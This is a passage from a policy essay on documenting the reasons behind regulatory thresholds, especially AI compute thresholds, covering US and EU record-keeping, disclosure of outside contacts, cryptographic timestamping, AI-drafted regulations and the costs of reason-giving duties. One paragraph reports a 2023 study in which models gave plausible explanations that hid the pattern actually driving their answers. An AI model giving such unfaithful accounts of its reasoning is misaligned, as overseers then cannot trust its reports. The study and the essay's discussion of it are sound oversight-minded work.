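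The Food and Drug Administration assembled the file for its smoked fish rule about six years after making the rule, partly from participants' memories. People who reconstruct a decision may well best remember the reasons that still look good. Officials can avoid this by dating each entry on the day they write it and closing the file on the day they decide. They can put anything they think of later in a separate, dated supplement, so that a reviewer can tell which reasons came before the decision and which came after.

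The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2013 that the file contain everything the agency "considered". Under its definition, an agency has considered a document if someone with real responsibility for the rule read it to judge whether it mattered. Officials may leave out a document that turns out to be about something else, but not one they disagreed with or decided not to rely on. Otherwise they could keep only the studies that support their threshold, and almost any threshold would look well founded. ACUS also advised agencies to name a custodian to collect the documents and record how the file was put together.

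ACUS would let an agency start the file as late as the day it publishes its proposal, provided it adds what it considered beforehand. Officials have usually picked a threshold by then, and they can easily forget a memo in which someone argued for a different one. Opening the file when somebody first suggests a number would be safer.

In a companion recommendation on science, ACUS encouraged agencies to credit the staff who contributed to an analysis, give the public access to the underlying data and disclose conflicts of interest in privately funded research. For an AI threshold, those disclosures would cover studies that AI developers paid for.

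Some changes to a rule come from outside the agency. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important draft rules before agencies publish them, and since 1993 an executive order has required agencies to disclose the substantive changes that follow. *Regulatory Reform*, a 1998 GAO report, examined 122 regulatory actions at four agencies and found complete public documentation for about 26 percent, some for 30 percent and none for 44 percent. Some rules in the last group may not have changed at all, because the order doesn't require an agency to say so. If agencies recorded "no changes" in those cases, readers could distinguish them from missing documentation.

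Much of the bargaining also takes place before the official review begins. In a passage quoted by the watchdog group POGO, the GAO wrote that formal reviews can last a single day, while informal ones can go on for weeks or months beforehand. The GAO objected that the disclosure rules covered only the formal period. If OIRA persuaded an agency to raise a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 during an informal review, the public file might contain only the second number. By March 2016, the White House's budget office, which includes OIRA, had carried out 9 of the GAO's 25 recommendations for making rulemaking more transparent, according to the GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2016).

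OIRA must disclose substantive contacts with people outside the government about rules under review. In *Regulatory Review Disclosure*, it promises to list the subject, date and participants of meetings. In 2003 the GAO looked at 25 rules that OIRA had significantly affected and found that outsiders had contacted OIRA about 11 of them. In seven of those cases OIRA's recommendations at least partly matched what the outsiders wanted, but the GAO couldn't tell whether the contacts had made any difference. A log would be more informative if it also included the threshold each company asked for and the evidence it offered, but readers still couldn't rule out that OIRA would have reached the same view on its own.

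A log for an AI threshold should start before drafting begins and include contacts with White House advisers, because outsiders may not be able to recover this information later. In 2002 the GAO sued to learn who had met with Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case because the head of the GAO had no standing to bring it.

### Secret papers

American agencies can generally withhold internal advice written before a decision, so that staff can speak frankly. Under freedom of information law, this protection expires 25 years after an official wrote the document. The Commerce Department could therefore refuse to release a staff memo about its 2024 reporting rule until 2049.

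ACUS found that some agencies leave such papers out of the file they give a court and don't mention the omission, while others list the omitted papers in a "privilege log". The log is much better for a later reviewer, who can learn from it, for example, that a memo comparing 10^25 with 10^26 exists, even if nobody outside the agency may read it yet.

Some evidence about dangerous models may have to stay secret. A model's training compute may be a trade secret, and a transcript in which a model helps design a pathogen could help somebody else do so. A regulator can split the record into a public summary and a sealed annex. The summary gives the threshold, the reasons for it and the general results, for example that four of nine models gave substantial help. The annex contains the transcripts and company figures. A reviewer from outside the agency, with a security clearance, then reads both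 and certifies publicly that the summary is fair.

When officials seal the annex, they should also set a date for opening it. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. An AI regulator could release internal advice on a similar schedule and have the cleared reviewer check periodically whether the test details are still dangerous.

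A sealed annex is useful only if people know it exists. In late 2024, outside researchers tried to break AI systems in an exercise for NIST, the federal standards institute. The report was finished but never released, a participant confirmed in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025). According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. An index entry with the report's title, date and custodian would have let anyone who later drafted a testing requirement know to ask for it, without revealing any of the exploits.

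### Lost papers and dead links

US agencies may destroy records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The Archives' *General Records Schedule 6.6* (2017) covered the papers agencies produce before they propose a rule, including options papers, decision memos and minutes of meetings at which officials evaluated the options. These papers are the most likely to explain why an agency chose one threshold over a nearby one. Agencies could destroy them six years after publishing the final rule or abandoning it, unless they had made them part of the rule's docket, so a reviewer looking for them after ten years might have found none.

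The Archives withdrew that part of the schedule in May 2020 because it did not reflect how agencies create and keep such records, according to National Archives' *Records Management; General Records Schedule (GRS); GRS Transmittal 31* (2020). Agencies that had relied on it must now submit their own schedules, as National Archives' *Federal Records Management* explains, so how long the records are kept depends on the agency. Legislators could set a simple minimum for AI thresholds by requiring agencies to keep the records for as long as the threshold, or any rule that copied it, is in force.

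EU institutions generally open their archives after 30 years, which for the AI Act negotiations means the 2050s. They have to sort their papers within 15 years and may discard those they think have no administrative or historical value. A reviewer who wants the papers about the 10^25 FLOP threshold should therefore request them well before 2038.

The people who drafted President Biden's 2023 order worked under a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978. It makes White House papers public property and sends them to the National Archives when a president leaves office. The public has no access for five years, and a president can restrict certain categories for up to 12 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). For Biden's papers, those periods end in January 2030 and January 2037. The restricted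 categories include confidential advice to the president, which could well cover a memo proposing the 10^26 threshold. Congressional committees, courts and the sitting president can sometimes see papers earlier.

The Act is now in dispute. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it was unconstitutional and that the president need not follow it. Seven weeks later Judge Bates ruled that the White House must keep complying (Bloomberg Government, *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). His order also covers text and Signal messages, according to a press release from CREW, one of the groups that sued (*Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). The administration appealed and maintains that the papers belong to President Trump (Johnson, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026).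 At the October hearing, appeals judges pressed its lawyer to say where the president's authority over the papers ends (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

The appeal could affect the records behind the November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres, because the National Security Council helped write the rule and the council's papers count as presidential records. If the administration wins, Trump could take the explanation of how much computing power is "significant" with him when he leaves office.

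When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, its text remained in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. His replacement order, also in the Federal Register (2025), required advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one, but did not order any papers destroyed. Outsiders mostly lost a way to find the records. In July 2024, a page on NIST's website matched individual tasks in the order to the drafts and software NIST had produced. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* page now contains a single sentence, which gives the dates the order was issued and rescinded.

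Copies help, but they can be incomplete. The National Archives keeps frozen copies of the Biden White House's websites and will not repair their broken links. AGORA's unofficial copy of the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* carries a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing, which matters because the threshold in some rules is in a table.

Pages can also disappear while a policy is still new. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing. It soon removed the details from its website, according to a Reuters review in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 no longer existed. Because a web address is a poor citation for a record meant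 to last ten years, drafters should save a dated copy of every page they cite and deposit a second set with another institution, such as a university library.

### Detecting changes

A file that survives may still have been altered. An official embarrassed by a failed forecast could quietly change it from "ten developers" to "twenty". Software can make such changes detectable, though people sometimes overestimate what each tool proves.

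The simplest tool is a version history, which keeps every earlier draft with its date and the editor's name. But an administrator who controls the system may be able to rewrite the history.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. For the word "hello" the string begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the original fingerprint can recalculate it years later and see whether a single character has changed. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to a long document, so a regulator can publish the fingerprint of a sealed annex without revealing its contents. (A very short secret, such as a company's name, needs a long random string added first. Otherwise anyone could hash likely names until one matched.)

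A forger could try to prepare two memos with the same fingerprint and later swap one for the other. If SHA-256 works as designed, finding such a pair takes about 2^128, or 3 × 10^38, attempts. That is more than a trillion times the 10^26 operations in today's thresholds. But hash functions become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers produced two different documents with the same fingerprint under an older function, SHA-1. Archivists therefore have to calculate new fingerprints with a stronger function while people still trust the old one.

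A hash contains no date, so the regulator sends it to an independent timestamping service, which attaches the time and digitally signs the result. The service never receives the document. EU law presumes that the time on a "qualified" timestamp is accurate.

| Tool | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Who changed what, and when | That an administrator left the history alone |
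| Hash | That the file matches the one hashed earlier | When anyone wrote it |
| Trusted timestamp | That the file existed by a certain time | That its contents are true, or were the real reason |

None of these tools can reveal a missing document. A dishonest official could timestamp two memos, one tying the threshold to the frontier and the other to a fixed level of danger, and later produce whichever was convenient. To guard against this, the regulator can hash and publish a numbered index of the whole file on the day of the decision. A reviewer who sees both memos on the index can ask for both, and can treat any memo that isn't listed as added to the file later.

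### Evidence that nobody can use

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies with public debt above 90 percent of GDP shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year. Three years later a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained their spreadsheet and noticed that a formula had skipped five countries. He and two colleagues corrected the formula, changed some other choices they disputed, and got average growth of 2.2 percent. They could not have found the skipped countries from the published average alone.

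A threshold's record should contain working files as well as results. The Commission's staff, for instance, published survey answers and an average of 34 percent, but not the steps between them. Plain formats such as text and CSV (a simple format for tables) are the most likely to open in 20 years. If a calculation needs a program, the drafters should save the code and the exact versions of the software it depends on.

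Test results are harder to preserve, because companies retire their models. A reviewer in 2035 may be unable to query a model from 2026. Testers should save every prompt and answer, the settings, the version of the questions and the scoring program, so that the reviewer can at least score the old answers by a newer method. If the developer released the model's weights, the record can include a hash of the weights file, so that the reviewer knows which version the testers used.

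Before the file closes, someone who did not work on the rule should try to reproduce the rule's main table using only the file. If they can't do it in the week of the decision, probably nobody will be able to ten years later.

### Someone to read it

Of the two best-known outside reviewers of regulatory reasoning, one works early in the process, and the other, the GAO, usually examines a decision after officials have made it. The GAO can check officials' claims against the facts, as it did with the limits on computer speed, but it can't block the decision, and the White House may refuse to give it documents.

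The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the Commission's impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. The Board is part of the Commission, though some of its members come from outside. In December 2020 it gave the AI Act's impact assessment a negative opinion, and it approved a substantially revised version the following March. The Board can therefore improve the reasons for a law while there is still time to change the law, which the GAO can seldom do.

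The board's weakness is that it sees only what the Commission sends it. It therefore never examined the 10^25 threshold, which negotiators added later, or the 2025 amendments, which had no impact assessment.

The record behind a threshold needs two kinds of reader. The first should be able to return an incomplete record before the rule takes effect, and the second should be independent of the regulator and have a legal right to see the sealed annex. The European Court of Auditors could probably take the second role in the EU, since it already audits how well EU policies work as well as how the money is spent. Legislators should also give the auditor a regular occasion to review the record, such as the report Congress required with every change to the computer limits.

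### Rules and explanations drafted by AI

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how a version of Google's Gemini could write regulations, the news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026. The presenter estimated that the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He entered a topic suggested by the audience and got something that looked like a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that the regulation's actual text seemed to be missing. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was not yet published.

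Staff also recalled the presenter calling most of what goes into a preamble "word salad". The preamble is the main public part of the record, where an agency explains its choice and answers its critics. The department was therefore proposing to automate the part a later reviewer needs most.

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a similar plan in a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. The presentation proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations, with lawyers editing the documents that the software drafted.

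That May, reporters at the news site NOTUS had found that a White House report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist. The Washington Post found traces of ChatGPT in some of the report's references, and the White House then corrected the online version. If officials had been required to save a copy of each source before citing it, they would have noticed that these studies were missing.

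Agencies have also used AI for years to sort public comments, which raises fewer objections but can still damage a record. Suppose a model sets aside 20,000 comments as duplicates or irrelevant. If officials read 300 of them at random and find nothing important, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the pile matters, but that could still be nearly 200 comments. In the cement case, one engineer's unanswered recalculation was enough to send the rule back. Officials should therefore read every comment that contains data or calculations, and log how the model defined its categories, which comments it merged and what the hand check found.

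For a draft written by a model, the log should contain the model's name and version, the date, the instructions, the documents supplied, the unedited output and the name of the person who checked each factual claim. The instructions are especially useful because they can show whether somebody had already chosen the threshold, as they would if the model was told to "write a justification for 10^26" rather than "compare these four thresholds".

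Orbea and Froude, of the legal organisation Democracy Forward, want courts to look harder at AI-assisted rules in three circumstances: when Congress left the agency a lot of discretion, when the AI analysed or drafted rather than searched or summarised, and when the rule affects rights or safety. An AI-written case for a compute threshold under a vague statute would probably meet all three. They also argue that current AI cannot weigh evidence and give reasons as the law requires. That claim is debatable and may not hold for future models, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it. Congress gives the decision to the agency, so officials have to decide and adopt the reasons as their own, however well a model can reason.

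Defenders of AI drafting can reply that agency heads have always signed explanations written by somebody else, and that courts judge the reasons rather than the author. This is a good reply about the justification, because whether the evidence in the file supports 10^26 doesn't depend on who wrote the preamble. It is less convincing about the history of the decision, because a lawyer who spends weeks on a preamble may notice that the evidence doesn't fit the number, and can tell a reviewer about it later. A well-written explanation used to be weak evidence that someone had done this work, but an official can now use AI to get equally fluent defences of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 in a few minutes.

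A reviewer also cannot assume that a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

A short memo by a named official, dated before the AI draft, is better evidence of reasoning than the draft itself. The memo should give the chosen threshold and the fact that mattered most in choosing it. Officials could also ask the model to argue from the same evidence for a slightly higher threshold and a slightly lower one. If those arguments look as good as the one for the chosen threshold, the official still has to explain the choice.

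## Do duties to give reasons improve decisions, and what do they cost?

A record of reasons helps whoever reviews a threshold later, even if keeping it doesn't change the original decision. Supporters often claim that officials also make better choices when they have to explain them. Psychologists have found this to be true only under certain conditions. Critics, mostly American legal scholars, argue that explanations can delay rules, disguise political choices as science, discourage frank writing and help well-funded opponents.

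### When explaining a decision improves it

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on how people think when they expect to justify their judgments to others. In one experiment, participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whichever side's evidence came first, as did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. Participants who learned this before reading did not show the bias.

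In another experiment, people gave their views on disputed political questions. Those who knew their audience was liberal or conservative moved towards its opinion, while those who didn't know its views considered more sides of the question. People who had already committed to a position mostly looked for arguments to defend it.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience has a legitimate reason to ask and cares more about how people reach a decision than about the result. In one study, business students decided whether to put more money into a product that was doing badly. Those who expected to be judged on their reasoning were less inclined to keep funding an earlier mistake than those who expected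 to be judged on the outcome.

Having to justify a judgement doesn't always improve it. When researchers asked people to predict students' grades from hours of study and irrelevant personal details, those who had to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant details more weight. *Do the Right Thing* tested advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found that accountability could lead managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate.

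These results suggest that a record works better if officials start it before they have a preferred number. Officials who fill it in after the vote are like the participants who had already committed themselves. An independent reader who sees the draft the week it is written would probably have more effect than a reviewer in 2035, provided the official can't guess which number the reader prefers. The 2035 reviewer's views are also unknown, which helps, but an official may care very little about a reader ten years away, and participants in the experiments usually expected to explain themselves within the hour.

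All this evidence is indirect. Most of the experiments gave short tasks to people with no stake in the answer, whereas regulators argue for months and have to please ministers, companies and colleagues.

### How much do explanations delay rules?

*Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) argued that American rulemaking had become rigid because courts, presidents and Congress kept adding requirements, a problem legal scholars call "ossification". McGarity thought assembling the record and writing the preambles might be the slowest part of making a rule. As a result, he argued, agencies would regulate late, abandon proposals or turn to less open methods, such as informal guidance.

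Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions against 2,718 final rules from the Department of the Interior, which regulates areas such as national parks and endangered species. They compared rules proposed up to 1975 with rules proposed from 1976 to 1990, after courts had begun to demand fuller explanations.

| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules issued within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
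| Final rules issued within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period, so it had not given up regulating. McGarity had worried about rules that took five years, but only 17 in the sample took that long. Agencies did slow down, though, taking about two years to finish 90 percent of their rules when one year had once been enough.

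The extra time may have had some benefit. In 1959 the Park Service could finish a rule by declaring that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without naming any. In a 1986 rule on signs and structures in a park near the White House, it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments and about as many on the rule's history and justification. Yackee and Yackee suggest that such explanations help the public hold officials to account. That is plausible, although we can't tell from a word count whether an explanation is better or just padded.

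Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had measured delay only from the publication of an agency's proposal, although most of the work comes earlier. In a study of 90 rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner, Barnes and Peters had found that the EPA took an average of four years to produce a proposal and another year and a half to finish the rule. Pierce also said that ossification affects mainly controversial, high-stakes rules. The government issues only about a hundred of these a year, so the problem would not show up in a large sample of minor rules.

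Pierce goes too far when he applies the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department and suggests that its rules really took six to eight years. Changing a park's rules on signs needs far less preparation than limiting a toxic chemical. But the Yackees' data give his second point some support. After 1973 the Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but fewer than 60 percent of its rules on endangered species. AI thresholds involve difficult science and angry opponents, as endangered species rules often do.

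Neither side separately measured the time officials spend writing down reasons. A broader study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though less so as a proposal aged. White House review and legal challenges can each take months, whatever the agency has written.

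Pierce himself gives the example of a board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to state reasons for everything it did, but no court could review its actions, and it had the necessary measures in place within five years. One nineteenth-century board doesn't prove much, but it suggests that the delay comes more from preparing for lawsuits than from explaining a decision. McGarity would probably agree. McGarity's Senate testimony defended the basic American model, under which an agency must explain a rule's basis and purpose.

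### Policy choices presented as science

A duty to give reasons can also produce false ones. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) describes how agencies present policy choices as if they were scientific conclusions. Scientists may be able to show that a chemical causes cancer in rats at high doses, but not how many people it will harm at very low ones. An agency has to fill the gap with an assumption, then decide how much risk is acceptable. If it describes the final number as a scientific finding, it avoids blame for both choices.

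Sometimes experiments can't close the gap. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, whose work Wagner drew on, pointed out that testing whether a small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent would take about eight billion mice. He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that scientists can't answer.

Some officials take part in the charade without noticing, and others do it deliberately. They have an incentive to, because judges tend to defer to an agency's scientific predictions and opponents find scientific findings harder to dispute than political preferences. But critics then attack the science, since it is the only reason the agency has given. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, warned that these contests further blur the line between policy and science.

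AI regulators could also easily hide a judgment about how much risk to accept behind a scientific claim, such as "research shows that serious risk begins at 10^26 operations." Researchers can measure how test scores rise with training compute, but they can't run the world many times to see how often a model trained with that much compute contributes to a disaster.

A field for bargained choices partly answers Wagner. It gives officials somewhere to write "the evidence supports anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and we chose 10^26 because two delegations could accept it". But officials may still have a motive to pretend that the evidence settled the number. Legislators can usually admit a bargain without legal risk, but an agency that admits one may lose in court if its statute doesn't allow it to consider compromise. Agencies will probably use the field honestly only if the law expressly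 allows them to choose for convenience or compromise within a range the evidence supports.

Officials can also make the opposite mistake and call something a judgment when evidence could settle it (Conrad 2003, *The Reverse Science Charade*, a chemical industry lawyer's response to Wagner). For example, an official might avoid counting the companies a rule covers by writing that limiting it to ten was "a policy choice". Drafters should therefore record what evidence they looked for before relying on judgment.

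### Do officials write less when others can read it?

If officials expect outsiders to read a record, they may leave out their doubts or settle difficult questions by telephone. Three archivists at Canada's National Archives expected to find this effect. *In Search of the Chill*, by Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, describes how archivists compared files in seven areas of government from before and after 1983, when the country's Access to Information Act took effect.

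They found no clear sign of it. The files on 24 aircraft contained the same kinds of information before and after the law. The diplomatic files on two prime ministers' visits to Moscow in 1971 and 1993 also contained the same kinds of information, including detailed notes of conversations between leaders. A public works file even included a memo about pressing ahead with the first phase of a project in Banff National Park because a pending environmental assessment might delay the second.

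The minutes of two committees got shorter in the 1980s. The archivists attributed this to administrative needs and the habits of whoever took the minutes, and found no direct evidence that the law was responsible. But minutes would also get shorter if the law discouraged people from keeping full records, and a committee arguing over a threshold is more like those two committees than an aircraft registry. In one notorious case, the Canadian Blood Committee decided in 1989 to destroy its recordings and transcripts so that nobody could request them.

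Badgley and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that it included only files that had reached the archives, and that the archivists worked for the government they were studying. Hazell's *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* also reported little evidence that officials had stopped writing things down. Neither study can rule out that officials began recording less of their most sensitive discussions, where a missing note is hardest to detect.

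Argenziano and Weeds raise a different worry, that officials may avoid gathering information if its release could embarrass them later. For example, an agency might not count the models above its threshold so that it can't be criticized for ignoring the count. A fixed list of fields in the record makes this avoidance harder, because a blank beside "expected coverage" is easy to notice.

The Canadian archivists' explanation for their results is that officials kept good files mainly because they needed them for their own work. Diplomats had to know what a foreign leader had said, and the Treasury Board, which oversees spending, needed a reliable record of earlier decisions. A committee that votes on a threshold using a one-page comparison of the options has a similar reason to write that page well, and would have much less reason to take care over a record written only for an archive.

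### Who benefits from more procedure?

Bagley (2019) argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that procedures meant to protect the public often help industry instead. Everyone has the same right to comment on a rule or challenge it, but using that right takes money and expertise. In the study of 90 EPA rules, industry submitted 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Industry also had 170 times as many meetings, letters and calls with the agency before it published a proposal. The agency was more likely to weaken a rule that attracted more comments.

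Bagley found a smaller imbalance in court. Of 106 challenges to agency rules in Washington's federal courts in 2015 and 2016, regulated companies or their trade associations brought 66, and public interest groups took part in 30. AI developers would have a further advantage because they know how much compute they use and what their models can do, while most of their critics have to estimate both.

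Bagley's account of a wetlands rule shows how little a thorough file can help. The EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers reviewed 1,200 scientific studies and answered more than a million comments. They first proposed a loose standard for which wetlands federal law protected, then adopted a distance limit because many commenters wanted a clear one. Several states sued, arguing that the final rule departed too far from the proposal, although many of them had asked for distance limits. An appeals court suspended the rule nationwide. By his account, the agencies still had no settled replacement seventeen years after the Supreme Court first faulted the old rules.

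One can reply that Bagley's main targets are opportunities for outsiders to intervene, and a record of reasons needn't create any. Such a record may even expose the imbalance he describes, if it lists who asked for which threshold. Bagley accepts that an agency may owe the public an explanation, but he denies that this settles how detailed the explanation must be or how strictly courts should review it. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, replied that lawyers should look for the mandatory procedures in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires only a brief explanation.

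Length matters here too. A small charity can read and criticise two pages, but may have to ignore two thousand.

Agency lawyers also fear that every candid sentence gives opponents something to quote. If an official writes that confidence in the evidence is low, a company's brief will probably repeat it. But leaving out reasons is also risky, because American courts have often rejected rules that lacked them. Agencies that lose in court usually recover at least some ground. In a study that Yackee and Yackee summarise, Jordan examined 61 rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. In all but five cases, the agency recovered at least part of what it had wanted, and many did so simply by explaining the rule again.

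The risk remains for an agency that can't spend two years in court. Legislators could reduce it by requiring a short record but barring courts from striking down a rule merely because the agency recorded doubts about it. An auditor could check the record instead of a court, which would be faster but weaker. Congress's auditors, for example, criticised the limits on computer speed but had no power to stop them.

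### A short record now or a full analysis later

Delay is the most serious of these costs for AI. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs would grow about 2,000-fold in the five and a half years that the EPA needed for an average rule on toxic air pollution:

4^5.5 ≈ 2,000

By then the models the drafters had studied would be irrelevant, and developers would have had no duties under the rule in the meantime. Candour and lawsuits matter less for most existing compute thresholds, because legislatures set them and courts barely review legislatures' reasons.

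A government that puts off explaining a threshold may never explain it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and any full explanation of the number would have come with the Commerce Department's final rule. President Trump revoked the order before the department issued that rule. A two-page explanation written at the time of the order would have stayed on record after the revocation.

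Those pages would also have taken little time to write. Pierce reports that his students, asked to imagine drafting a major proposal that could survive in court, expected the work to take thousands of hours. Four officials who each spend a day on a short record use about 32 hours. They will get some estimates wrong, such as the number of companies that can afford a large training run, but a reviewer can correct a wrong estimate much more easily than recover a missing one.

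An analysis finished two years later would have better data, but about different models. The largest training runs would by then be 16 times bigger, and the analysts would know how the rule had turned out. They could judge whether the threshold was still sensible, but their account of why it was chosen would be unreliable. Experiments on accountability suggest that they would also be inclined to defend the threshold.

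A full analysis is worth waiting for when a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse, for example if a company whose model crossed the threshold needed a licence to release it. A duty to notify the government costs much less and can begin on the basis of a short record. Legislators could start with notification and add heavier duties once the regulator has published a full analysis, which could use the information that companies report. They should require the analysis itself, not just a promise of one, before adding those duties, because a promised analysis can arrive after the law it was meant to inform, as the European Commission's did for its farm proposal.
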